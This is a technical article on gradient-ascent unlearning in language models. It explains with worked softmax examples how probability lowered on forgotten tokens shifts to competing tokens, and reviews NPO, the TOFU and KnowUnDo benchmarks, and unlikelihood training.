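# Probability redistribution to competing tokens in gradient-ascent unlearning

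## Forgetting by lowering likelihood

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. Developers of large language models want this because European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, authors object to models that reproduce their books, and some training text explains things that a public chatbot should not explain. Deleting the text and retraining from the start would meet all of these demands, but for a large model this is too expensive to repeat at every request. Practical methods therefore train the existing model a little further, and one widely used family trains it to give the unwanted text less probability.

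A language model's next-token probabilities always sum to one, so lowering the probability of one token raises the probability of others. The model may then state the same fact in other words, in which case the fact has not been removed, or it may repeat a single word endlessly.

### From hidden state to probability

Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000 entries. Given the text so far, the model computes the probability of each token coming next. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) presents a set of questions about invented authors. One question is "What genre of books does Carmen Montenegro predominantly write in?", and the reference answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." When the model is given the question and the answer up to "genre of", the next token of the answer, "Historical", is the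 target token, and every other token in the vocabulary is a competing token.

Each layer of the model computes a vector, the hidden state, at each position in the text. The last layer's hidden state, $h$, meets the output head (also called the unembedding), a matrix that holds one vector $w_v$ for each token $v$. Their dot product is the token's logit, a raw score:

$$z_v = w_v \cdot h$$

The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each one and divides by the sum over the whole vocabulary:

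$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

A toy vocabulary of four tokens shows what the division does. Let the logits be 5 for "Historical", 2 for "Romance", 1 for "Science" and 0 for "the". The softmax gives "Historical" 93 percent and "Romance" just under 5. Now lower the logit of "Historical" to 1 and leave the others alone. "Historical" drops to 20 percent and "Romance" climbs to 53, although its own score has not moved. (In actual training the other logits move as well, which complicates the picture.)

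The probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. Ordinary training minimizes the next-token loss, which is the negative logarithm of this product.

### The model that never saw the text

An unlearning task divides the training data into a forget set, which holds the texts or question-answer pairs the model is to unlearn, and a retain set, which holds the texts on which its behaviour should stay the same. The usual ideal is a model trained on the retain set alone. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) propose reserving the word "unlearning" for attempts to match that retrained model. They define training and unlearning as random procedures. Approximate unlearning succeeds when the distribution of unlearned models is within a chosen distance of the distribution of retrained models, measured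 in terms of either parameters or behaviour.

This standard requires an unlearned model to match the retrained model's probabilities for the competing tokens, not just to give the target token a low probability. A model that had never been trained on text about Carmen Montenegro would still have learned that novelists write in genres, and it would presumably spread its probability over several of them, including "Historical". Yoon and colleagues point out that a retrained model can give partly correct answers, so a lower score on the forget set is not always better.

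Two models with the same loss can still differ in how they distribute probability among the incorrect answers. In *Loss is Not Behavior*, Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026) trained small networks to classify handwritten digits, used several methods to make them unlearn one digit, and compared the results at the same forget-set loss as the retrained network. The outputs still differed widely between methods and from the retrained network. The size of these differences may not carry over from an image classifier with a handful of classes to a language model, but the reason for them does, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens leaves far more ways to distribute the remaining probability.

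### Gradient ascent, GradDiff and NPO

Gradient ascent (GA) came to language models from work on image classifiers. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, took the ordinary training objective and reversed its sign on the sequences to be forgotten. Written as a quantity to minimize, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N_F}\sum_{(x,y)\in \mathcal{D}_F}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

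where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\mathcal{D}_F$ for the forget set, $N_F$ for the number of examples in it, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability the model gives to text $y$ after prompt $x$. The intuition is that if descending the loss taught the model the text, climbing it should undo the lesson. Jang and colleagues tried this on GPT-Neo, a family of open models, at sizes from 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters. They reported little or no loss of general ability in the larger ones, though forgetting many sequences at once did substantial damage.

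The method was appealing because it needed little. In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) pointed out that GA requires only examples of what the model should not produce, which developers can collect from user reports or from testers who try to provoke bad answers. The standard way of aligning a model with human preferences also needs examples of good answers, often written by people. GA takes about as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning, which is a short further round of training.

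Used alone, GA tends to damage the rest of the model. A common remedy adds the ordinary loss on the retain set $\mathcal{D}_R$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GradDiff}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_R}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

$\lambda$ is the weight of the second term, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the set named in its subscript. Maini and colleagues call this version Gradient Difference (GradDiff). They use $\lambda = 1$ and draw one retain example for each forget example.

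Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, traced the damage to the GA loss itself. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so the loss continues to reward further decreases long after the text has become wildly improbable, and in their runs on the TOFU questions the model's general performance soon fell to zero. Their replacement, negative preference optimization (NPO), is

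$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_F}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before unlearning and $\beta$ is a positive constant. At the start, the current model is identical to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the ratio is one and the loss is $(2/\beta)\log 2$. As the forget text becomes less likely, the ratio and the loss both approach zero, which is the loss's lower bound. Each example's contribution to the gradient also shrinks. As $\beta$ approaches zero, this shrinking disappears and the gradient approaches that of GA.

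NPO is adapted from direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one over the worse. Zhang and colleagues treat the forget text as the worse answer and drop the better answer, because an unlearning request does not include one. The resulting loss no longer refers to any answer the model should prefer.

### An unspecified beneficiary

The GA and NPO losses depend on the current model only through $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability of the text to be forgotten. For example, two models might each give "Historical" a probability of 0.001 after "genre of", while one gives nearly all the remaining probability to "period" (as in "period novels") and the other gives it to a blank space. If both models assign the same probabilities to the answer's other tokens, their losses are equal. Minimizing either loss lowers the probability of the forget text,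 but neither loss has a term for which tokens should gain that probability. GradDiff's retain term does reward particular tokens, but only in the retain texts, and it affects the forget positions indirectly, through shared parameters.

In early work on gradient-ascent unlearning, Yao and colleagues wrote that with only negative examples they had no information about what a desirable output would look like, and they accepted nonsense strings as a success. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), gives gradient ascent's failure to specify a new output as one motive for later methods.

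Yao and colleagues applied GA to harmful answers in OPT-1.3B, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters. After about 200 batches, the loss on those answers had passed 60, a very high value, yet the model still gave harmful replies to harmful prompts. A plausible explanation is that probability had moved from the exact wordings in the forget set to other wordings that were no less harmful. After about 1,000 batches, the model replied to the same prompts with only whitespace, and it also answered harmless questions with nonsense.

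### Suppression and removal

Whether a drop in probability counts as forgetting depends on what changed inside the model. Ren and colleagues distinguish two aims: removal, which changes the model so that it no longer encodes the knowledge, and suppression, which leaves the knowledge encoded but makes the model less likely to output it. They class GA and NPO as methods intended for removal, but argue from later experiments that such methods mostly suppress. Yoon and colleagues also sort methods by their primary aim, but they class GA and NPO as "output likelihood suppression".

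Some of the evidence comes from attempts to recover the knowledge. Ren and colleagues report that a model unlearned with GA could fail on a full question but still answer correctly when given only part of it, and that further training on harmless related text can restore knowledge that seemed lost. However, recovery does not always prove that the model kept the knowledge, because they also describe attacks that adjust a model's input vectors directly and are strong enough to extract text the model has never seen. In that case, the knowledge comes from the attack.

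Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* that if training merely moves probability from a true answer to a few false ones, the association with the true answer survives, and a question that rules out the false ones can bring it back. In their example, a model answers Berlin when asked where the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach was born, but picks the correct answer, Rantzau, from a list. They count NPO among the methods that work this way and describe it as raising the probability of false statements relative to true ones. The NPO loss contains no false statements, so any such rise would be a by-product of the softmax. Their probing questions do not establish whether NPO works this way, because it harmed their 8-billion-parameter model so badly that they left it out of the later comparisons.

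Ren and colleagues suggest that a legal duty to delete data may require removal, while suppression may be enough for a filter against harmful instructions.

### Benchmarks and the usual measures

TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) contains 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 authors invented with the help of GPT-4, 4,000 pairs in all. Because the authors do not exist, no model can know them from its earlier training. Experimenters first fine-tune a model on the whole set, then have it forget 1, 5 or 10 percent of the authors (40, 200 or 400 questions). For comparison, they fine-tune a second copy of the original model without those authors, called the retrained model. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the de facto testbed for language models, and *ICCU* (2026) keeps the same splits.

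*To Forget or Not?* (Tian, Liang and colleagues, 2024) introduced KnowUnDo, which tests whether a method can forget some facts about a subject and keep others. Its privacy part covers 60 invented authors, with 510 questions to unlearn, about details such as home address, email and parents, and 549 to retain, about details such as genre and awards. Its copyright part covers 30 real books. The model should stop rewriting or extending each book (477 questions) but still be able to review or recommend it (1,113 questions).

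Three measures recur in studies on these benchmarks:

- Probability, in TOFU's version, is $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the reference answer. This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Ren and colleagues define it as the arithmetic mean, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.
- ROUGE-L recall is the share of the reference answer's words that also appear, in the same order, in the answer the model generates.
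- Perplexity, computed on the reference answer, is one divided by the geometric mean above. High perplexity on a forget answer suggests forgetting, and on other text it suggests damage.

None of the three metrics distinguishes a paraphrase from gibberish. Probability and perplexity measure only how likely the reference answer's wording is. ROUGE-L scores the model's output, but only by counting the words it shares with the reference answer. For the example above, Maini and colleagues give the paraphrase "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction," which reveals the whole fact but matches only five of the reference answer's ten words, for a score of 0.5. A false answer that keeps the original sentence but ends in "Romance" matches eight, for a score of 0.8. Gibberish scores near zero, which is the best possible score on the forget set, and Maini and colleagues found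 extremely low ROUGE alongside gibberish. KnowUnDo's Unlearn Success metric is no stricter, since it counts any top prediction other than the reference answer as a success.

TOFU also has a measure, the truth ratio, that takes other wordings into account. It divides the average probability of several false answers by the probability of a paraphrase of the true one, with both adjusted for length. Maini and colleagues then test statistically whether the ratios on the forget set follow the same distribution in the unlearned and retrained models, and they call the p-value "forget quality". According to Yoon and colleagues, several later studies use TOFU without the retrained model and count an answer as forgotten when the model fails to reproduce it.

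## One gradient-ascent step on a single next-token distribution

The lost probability is easiest to follow at one position in one text. Suppose the hidden state $h$ there stays fixed and training changes only the output head. The gradient of the loss then determines exactly how much each competing token gains or loses.

### The change in each logit

At one position, the GA loss is the logarithm of the target token's probability. With $y$ for the target token, the softmax gives

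$$\log p_y = z_y - \log \sum_u e^{z_u}$$

The target's logit appears both on its own and inside the sum, while a competitor's logit appears only inside the sum. The derivatives are therefore

$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_y} = 1 - p_y, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_i} = -p_i \quad (i \neq y)$$

Training reduces the loss by moving each logit against its derivative. For a step of size $s$,

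$$z_y \to z_y - s(1 - p_y), \qquad z_i \to z_i + s\,p_i$$

The target's logit falls by $s(1-p_y)$, and each competitor's logit rises in proportion to its current probability. The competitors' rises add up to the same amount.

The update adds $-\eta(1-p_y)h$ to the target's vector in the output head and $\eta\,p_i h$ to each competitor's vector, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $h$ is the hidden state. The dot product of these changes with $h$ gives the logit changes above, with step size $s = \eta\lVert h\rVert^2$.

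Take the four-token vocabulary from before and suppose that the model gives "Historical" a probability of 0.60 after "genre of". One step with $s = 1$, a size chosen to make the changes easy to see, has this effect:

| Token | Before | Change in logit | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Historical" (target) | 0.600 | −0.40 | 0.454 |
| "Romance" | 0.250 | +0.25 | 0.362 |
| "Science" | 0.100 | +0.10 | 0.125 |
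| "the" | 0.050 | +0.05 | 0.059 |

The probability of "Historical" falls by 0.146, and "Romance" gains 77 percent of that, although it held only 62.5 percent of the competitors' probability before the step. The difference between the target's logit and a competitor's also shrinks most for the most likely competitor, by 0.65 for "Romance" compared with 0.45 for "the".

Ordinary training uses the same derivatives with the opposite sign. It raises the target's logit by $s(1-p_y)$, which shrinks as the model learns the token and $p_y$ approaches one. Under GA, the factor $1-p_y$ grows as training succeeds, from 0.40 at $p_y = 0.60$ to 0.99 at $p_y = 0.01$, so each step lowers the target's logit most when the model has almost stopped predicting it.

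### Pushing down an unlikely token

Now let "Romance" lead with 0.60 and let the target, "Historical", have only 0.01. The step size is again 1.

| Token | Before | Change in logit | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Romance" | 0.600 | +0.60 | 0.692 |
| "Science" | 0.250 | +0.25 | 0.203 |
| "the" | 0.140 | +0.14 | 0.102 |
| "Historical" (target) | 0.010 | −0.99 | 0.002 |

The target's probability was already low, and it falls by less than 0.008. "Romance" nevertheless gains 0.092, more than nine tenths of it from "Science" and "the", which do not appear explicitly in the loss. These two tokens lose probability even though their logits rise, because the logit of "Romance" rises more and the softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

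Ren and Sutherland (2024) named this concentration of probability the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They analysed a classifier that turns a fixed feature vector into logits through one trainable matrix, which is the same model as a fixed hidden state with a trainable output head. They proved that a gradient-ascent step on one class always lowers that class's probability and raises that of the most likely of the other classes.

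The idea of the proof is easiest to see if the softmax is divided through by its own numerator. For the likeliest competitor, $m$,

$$p_m = \frac{1}{\sum_u e^{z_u - z_m}}$$

The step lowers the target's logit and raises $z_m$ by $s\,p_m$. No other competitor's logit rises by more, because none has a higher probability. The target's term in the sum therefore shrinks and no other term grows, so the sum gets smaller and $p_m$ gets larger. This holds for any vocabulary and any step size, provided that the hidden state does not change and no other training example affects the output head in the same step.

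The other competitors have no such guarantee. For a small step, the rate at which competitor $i$ gains probability is

$$\frac{dp_i}{ds} = p_i\left(p_i + p_y - \sum_v p_v^2\right)$$

Competitor $i$ gains only if $p_i$ is greater than $\sum_v p_v^2 - p_y$. The sum of squares is the chance that two independent draws from the distribution give the same token, so it is large when a few tokens dominate. In the first example it is 0.435, less than the target's 0.60, so every competitor gains. In the second it is 0.442, so the threshold is $0.442 - 0.01 = 0.432$, which only "Romance" exceeds. If the target is the most likely token, the sum of squares cannot exceed $p_y$, so a small step raises every competitor. Competitors can lose probability to each other only once one of them is more likely than the target.

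Ren and Sutherland described the same pattern in several cases. If all classes start out equally likely, the lost probability spreads evenly over the others. If the distribution is slightly uneven, the less likely classes tend to lose probability. If one competitor already holds most of the probability, all the others lose probability to it. A less likely target, a higher learning rate and a longer feature vector each make the effect stronger.

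They checked these cases in a simulation with 50 classes, a random feature vector and a learning rate of 0.5:

- With every class near 0.02, pushing one class down raised the others evenly.
- With most of the probability on classes 5 to 11, pushing down class 11, the likeliest, raised classes 6, 9 and 10 and left the rest almost unchanged.
- From the same starting point, pushing down class 42, whose probability was about 0.00001, produced a large rise in class 11. Every other class fell, including 6, 9 and 10.

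With 1,000 classes the last result was more pronounced, though Ren and Sutherland thought that a longer feature vector might be the reason.

*SPS* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later study of reinforcement learning for mathematical reasoning, attributes squeezing to the softmax denominator. In this account, pushing down a token with negligible probability mainly increases the denominator, which lowers the probability of nearly every token but hardly affects the dominant one. The denominator grows by 58 percent in the second example, but lowering the target logit only shrinks it. Most of the growth comes from the higher logit of "Romance". The larger denominator therefore explains why "Science" and "the" lose probability, but the unequal rises in the logits explain why "Romance" gains it.

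*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take both images and text, limits the squeezing effect to cases where the rejected answer is an "easy negative", an answer the model already considers poor. This fits the second example but not the first, where "Romance" also takes a disproportionate share. The two papers appear to define squeezing differently. Ren and Sutherland count any concentration on the leading competitor as squeezing and treat an unlikely target as the severe case.

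### Repeated steps

Unlearning runs usually start from a model that has memorized the forget set, so the target tokens begin as likely ones, as in the first example. Continued training makes them unlikely. If the step in the first example is repeated with $s = 1$, the probabilities develop as follows:

| Steps | "Historical" (target) | "Romance" | "Science" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
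| 1 | 0.454 | 0.362 | 0.125 | 0.059 |
| 2 | 0.266 | 0.527 | 0.143 | 0.064 |
| 3 | 0.102 | 0.712 | 0.132 | 0.054 |
| 4 | 0.024 | 0.854 | 0.088 | 0.034 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.934 | 0.045 | 0.016 |

Every competing token gains probability in the first two steps. From the third step on, only "Romance" gains, and by the fifth, "Science" and "the" are well below their starting probabilities. The gap between the logits of "Romance" and "Science" widens at every step, so with enough steps "Romance" ends up with nearly all the probability.

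NPO follows the same path in this model, but more slowly. Its gradient is the GA gradient multiplied by

$$\frac{2r^\beta}{1 + r^\beta}$$

where $r$ is the probability ratio in the NPO loss. This shrinking factor is the same for every token in the vocabulary, so it reduces $s$ without changing how a small step divides the lost probability among the competitors. An NPO run that has stopped early on this path can leave several competitors with more probability than they had at the start, while GA keeps going until one of them dominates.

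Ren and Sutherland looked for squeezing in language models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), the method from which NPO derives. They tracked the probabilities of many possible answers to the same prompts. The preferred answers became less likely over time, as did the rejected ones, rewordings of both, and unrelated sentences. To find where the probability had gone, they recorded the probability of the model's most likely token at each position in the preferred answers. The average total log-probability of these top tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this rise could explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after this kind of training.

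They also tested whether squeezing is worse when the target is unlikely. Before DPO, they fine-tuned the model on the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones, which made the rejected answers more likely before DPO began to push them down. The other answers then lost probability more slowly, and the top tokens gained it more slowly. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's answers to those of the standard model in 69 percent of comparisons, and Claude did so in 60 percent. This is better evidence for the mechanism than the curves alone, because the intervention changed the starting probability of the rejected answers and squeezing weakened as predicted. It is still indirect evidence about unlearning, because DPO, unlike GA, raises a preferred answer while lowering the rejected one and pushes less once the model separates the two.

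In the doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, which includes this work, Ren (2025) calls squeezing a consequence of "improperly applied gradient ascent". Judging by the table above, GA on a memorized text starts in the mild case and causes the severe one by continuing after it has succeeded.

### Is the lost probability shared in proportion?

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, make a different prediction. They argue that GA mainly lowers the target's logit and leaves the ratios between the competitors' probabilities as they were. As the target's probability approaches zero, a competitor that started at $p_i$ would then end at

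$$p_i' = \frac{p_i}{1 - p_y}$$

where $p_y$ is the target's probability before unlearning. The argument depends on an assumption that they state, namely that the update to the softmax's normalization term is uniform. In the logit update above it is not uniform: differentiating that term is what gives each competitor a rise of $s\,p_i$, which is larger for likelier tokens. The ratio between two competitors $i$ and $j$ therefore changes at every step:

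$$\frac{p_i'}{p_j'} = \frac{p_i}{p_j}\, e^{s(p_i - p_j)}$$

Proportional sharing is exact only if the competitors' logits do not move, or all move by the same amount. It is a fair approximation when the competitors have similar probabilities or when the total movement is small.

In the first example, one gradient step gives "Romance" 0.362, "Science" 0.125 and "the" 0.059. Sharing the same lost probability among the competitors in proportion to their initial probabilities would give 0.341, 0.137 and 0.068. After five steps the gap is much larger, with "Romance" at 0.934 and "Science" at 0.045, compared with 0.622 and 0.249 under proportional sharing. In the second example, the gradient step lowers the probabilities of "Science" and "the", whereas proportional sharing would raise every competitor's probability slightly.

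Zhai and colleagues use their formula to argue that probability can move from the target to a synonym, so that the model remains as certain as before and can still express the fact. Correcting the formula strengthens this argument whenever the synonym is the leading competitor, because the synonym then gains more than its proportional share.

Their related claim, that GA does not guarantee greater uncertainty, also holds in the repeated example. Entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, rises from 1.03 to 1.15 nats after the first step, then drops to 0.29 by the fifth. With proportional sharing, it would still be 0.92 at the fifth step. GA can therefore make the model less certain about the next token at first, then more certain than it was before unlearning if the run continues on the same text.

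### Different logit changes, same loss

The gradient step is only one way to reduce the target's probability. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unlearners Can Lie* that training can satisfy the GA loss either by lowering the target's logit or by raising the logits of other tokens. Each of the four rows below lowers the probability of "Historical" from 0.600 to 0.454, so the GA loss is the same in all of them.

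| Change in logits | "Historical" | "Romance" | "Science" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient step on all four tokens | 0.454 | 0.362 | 0.125 | 0.059 |
| "Historical" lowered by 0.59 | 0.454 | 0.341 | 0.137 | 0.068 |
| "Romance" raised by 0.83 | 0.454 | 0.433 | 0.076 | 0.038 |
| "the" raised by 2.01 | 0.454 | 0.189 | 0.076 | 0.281 |

The second row shows the proportional sharing described by Zhai and colleagues. In the last row, the token that was least likely at the start ends up with more than a quarter of the probability, and the probability of "Romance" falls.

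The gradient step lowers the target logit and raises competitor logits because, for small steps, this combination reduces the loss most for a given distance moved in logit space. That distance is 0.48 for the gradient step, against 0.59, 0.83 and 2.01 for the others. However, training changes a model's weights, and equal movements in the weights can produce unequal movements in the logits. If a small change in the hidden state can raise the logit of "the" substantially, which depends partly on the directions of the token vectors in the output head, the outcome can be closer to the last row.

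Gu and colleagues gave models of 7 to 8 billion parameters multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and measured the entropy of the first token of the reply. After GA and NPO this entropy was extremely low, meaning that probability was concentrated on few tokens, which fits the squeezing effect. However, the tokens with the highest logits were often rare or irrelevant to the question. The single-position model does not predict this, since a rare token would seldom have been the leading competitor before unlearning.

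In one test by Gu and colleagues, the questions had a fifth option, E, which read "I don't know". An NPO-trained model chose E 71.0 percent of the time, and 71.1 percent of the time when they replaced its text with an irrelevant sentence. In a further test, they shuffled the position of the "I don't know" option, and the model chose that option 19 percent of the time, which is about chance. The probability had apparently moved to the letter E regardless of the text beside it.

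Unlearning badly damaged these models overall. Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, answered 1,591 general-knowledge questions correctly before NPO and 53 after it. The low entropy therefore occurs after heavy training and may not occur in milder runs.

NPO's loss approaches its lower bound as the forget text becomes very unlikely. Gu and colleagues are therefore wrong to attribute the damage partly to this loss becoming unbounded there, as GA's does.

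### Positions and prompts share parameters

The guarantee that the leading competitor gains applies to one update at one position. A language model uses the same output head at every position, so the update also changes predictions elsewhere. If only the output head changes, the effect at another position with hidden state $h'$ is

$$\Delta z_v(h') = \frac{h \cdot h'}{\lVert h \rVert^2}\, \Delta z_v(h)$$

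for every token $v$. The second position receives the same pattern of rises and falls as the first, scaled by the similarity of the two hidden states. Its own probabilities have no influence on the pattern. If a step raises "Romance" after "genre of" in one author's answer, it also raises "Romance" at similar positions in other authors' answers, including those in the retain set.

Effects add up across the thousands of positions in a forget set of 400 questions. A token that is a plausible competitor at many positions gets many small increases and may overtake a token that was the runner-up at just one. The token that ends up most probable at a given position can therefore differ from the one the single-position model predicts.

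When training changes all the layers, the hidden states move as well. Ren and Sutherland write the effect of a small update on prompt $x_u$ upon the predictions for prompt $x_o$ as a product of three matrices:

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\, A(x_o)\, K(x_o, x_u)\, G(x_u)$$

$G$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits at $x_u$, which for GA is the vector derived at the start. $K$, the empirical neural tangent kernel, measures how much a parameter change that moves the logits at $x_u$ also moves those at $x_o$. $A$ accounts for the softmax at $x_o$. With a fixed hidden state and a trainable output head, $K$ multiplies every logit change by $h \cdot h'$. In a full network, $K$ can also make a change in one token's logit directly change another's, so the proof for the leading competitor no longer applies.

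For a whole answer, the right-hand side becomes a sum over the answer's positions. Ren and Sutherland assume the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable during training, and report experiments that support this. They also say squeezing can be more complicated when a model predicts sequences and receives upward and downward pushes together. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which applies the same formula to models that refuse harmless requests, avoids some of this complexity by analysing only the first token of each answer.

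In Ren and Sutherland's analysis, raising a preferred answer cancels the effect of lowering a rejected one when both follow the same context, but squeezing still dominates when the contexts are dissimilar. GradDiff's retain examples contain different questions from its forget examples, so the upward push from its retain term is unlikely to prevent squeezing at the forget positions.

During training, the model predicts each token of the forget answer from the answer's own earlier tokens. When it generates an answer, the first token that differs from the forget answer creates a context that the forget set does not contain. For instance, if the model generates "period" after "genre of", its next prediction follows "genre of period", where GA never pushed any token down directly. GA affects that prediction only through shared parameters.

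Shared parameters can also lower the probability of competitors that the softmax favours. In the DPO experiments, rewordings of a rejected answer lost probability along with it, though more slowly, because the model represents similar answers in similar ways. A paraphrase of a forget answer may gain probability because its tokens are leading competitors at the forget positions, but its similarity to the forget answer also pulls its probability down. The single-position model is not enough to determine which effect is stronger.

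## Unlikelihood training, an earlier loss with the same side effect

Any loss that depends only on one token's probability changes the logits in the same proportions as gradient ascent, because the softmax determines those proportions. Unlikelihood training, introduced in 2019 to stop language models from repeating themselves, uses such a loss, so it also pushes competing tokens up.

### A penalty on repeated words

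Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, trained a 16-layer model on more than 100 million words of Wikipedia and had it continue passages by always choosing the most likely next word. In the continuations, 44 percent of four-word sequences were repeats, compared with 0.6 percent in human text. One continuation, from a sentence about the languages in a song, soon repeated only the word "Portuguese".

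Their remedy, unlikelihood training, penalizes unwanted tokens. If the model gives an unwanted token $c$ the probability $p_c$, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}} = -\log(1 - p_c)$$

This penalty is zero when $p_c$ is zero and grows without limit as $p_c$ approaches one. At each position, the unwanted tokens are all those that have already occurred in the passage, except the correct next token. Welleck and colleagues added the penalty to the ordinary next-token loss with a weight $\alpha$. In a second stage, they also had the model generate continuations and penalized the tokens in any repeated four-word sequence. The first stage reduced repeats to 28 percent and the second to 6 percent, while perplexity rose only from 25.6 to about 27.

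### The gradient of the penalty alone

The derivative of the penalty with respect to $p_c$ is $1/(1-p_c)$. The softmax gives $\partial p_c/\partial z_c = p_c(1-p_c)$ for the token's own logit and $\partial p_c/\partial z_i = -p_c\,p_i$ for any other token's. Multiplying these together gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}}{\partial z_c} = p_c, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}}{\partial z_i} = -\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}\,p_i \quad (i \neq c)$$

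A training step of size $s$ therefore lowers the unwanted token's logit by $s\,p_c$ and raises every other token's logit in proportion to its own probability. This step equals the GA step on the same token multiplied by $p_c/(1-p_c)$, the odds of the unwanted token. In the four-token example, "Historical" has a probability of 0.60, so the odds are 1.5. The penalty lowers the logit of "Historical" by 0.60, compared with 0.40 under GA, and raises the logit of "Romance" by 0.375, compared with 0.25 under GA.

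The odds multiply every token's logit change by the same amount, as NPO's shrinking factor does, so squeezing also occurs under unlikelihood training. The losses differ in how large their updates are at each stage of training.

### The sign change at one half

In Welleck and colleagues' full loss, the ordinary term pulls against the penalty. Ordinary training lowers the logit of every token except the correct one, by $s\,p_i$ for token $i$. For a token that is neither correct nor unwanted, the net change is

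$$\Delta z_i = s\,p_i\left(\alpha\,\frac{p_c}{1-p_c} - 1\right)$$

The sign changes where $\alpha$ times the odds equals one, which is at $p_c = 1/(1+\alpha)$. For $\alpha = 1$ that is 0.5, the value that Welleck and colleagues report. The table follows a bystander token with a probability of 0.10, with $\alpha = 1$ and $s = 1$:

| Unwanted token's probability | Ordinary loss | Penalty | Net change in bystander's logit |
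|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.10 | +0.025 | −0.075 |
| 0.5 | −0.10 | +0.10 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −0.10 | +0.40 | +0.30 |

Welleck and colleagues describe the change above 0.5 as an increase in the bystander's probability, which is correct for a small step. When the unwanted token's probability is below 0.5, the bystander's logit falls, but its probability can still rise if the unwanted token's logit falls by enough.

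GA has no ordinary loss at the forget positions to hold bystanders down, so their logits rise whatever the target's probability.

### Does the loss lower the correct token?

Two later papers criticized unlikelihood training for its effects on tokens that it does not penalize. Lin, Han and Joty (2021), in *Straight to the Gradient*, argued that the combined loss can lower the correct token's probability, $p_k$. Their argument concerns the case above the threshold, for example $\alpha = 1$ and $p_c > 0.5$, where the size of the gradient on the correct token's logit is more than one and increases with $p_k$. They reason that training shrinks gradients towards zero, so it must reduce $p_k$.

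The argument fails because gradient descent moves each logit against the sign of its gradient, whether or not this makes the gradient smaller. By their own formula, the correct token's gradient is

$$-(1-p_k) - \alpha\,\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}\,p_k$$

This is always negative, so a descent step always raises the logit. If the unwanted token has probability 0.6 and the correct token 0.2, the ordinary loss raises the correct token's logit by 0.8 and the penalty adds another 0.3. The correct token's probability also rises, at least for a small step, because a token with probability above 0.5 is the most likely one, and pushing down the most likely token raises all its competitors.

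In their experiments, unlikelihood training made GPT-2, an open model from 2019, worse at predicting text. After fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, the model's perplexity was 13.2 with the ordinary loss, 16.1 with unlikelihood training and 14.2 with their own method, ScaleGrad, which changes the gradient to favour words that have not yet appeared. ScaleGrad also left fewer repeated three-word sequences, 14 percent compared with 29, and human judges preferred its continuations to those of unlikelihood training in 70.5 percent of comparisons. On news summaries, unlikelihood training slightly lowered a word-overlap score on one dataset, from 48.73 to 48.54, and slightly raised it on another, from 41.87 to 42.03.

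Higher perplexity means the correct tokens became less likely on average, but Lin and colleagues did not measure the correct token's probability at positions above the threshold. Shared parameters could also explain the higher perplexity. A common word such as "the" has usually occurred earlier in a passage, so the loss penalizes it at most positions, and some of that penalty probably carries over to positions where "the" is correct.

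### Irrelevant tokens that start to repeat

The second criticism is closer to the problem in unlearning. In *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) divide the vocabulary at each position into the correct token, the unwanted tokens and the irrelevant tokens, which are all the rest. They derive the gradient of the penalty alone and point out that it raises the probability of irrelevant tokens, which may then become the new repeated words.

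They also found that the penalty can raise the probability of a token it is meant to lower. When several tokens are unwanted, the penalty on each one pushes the others up. If two of them have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.1, the second gets a downward push of 0.1 from its own penalty and an upward push of 0.23 from the penalty on the first.

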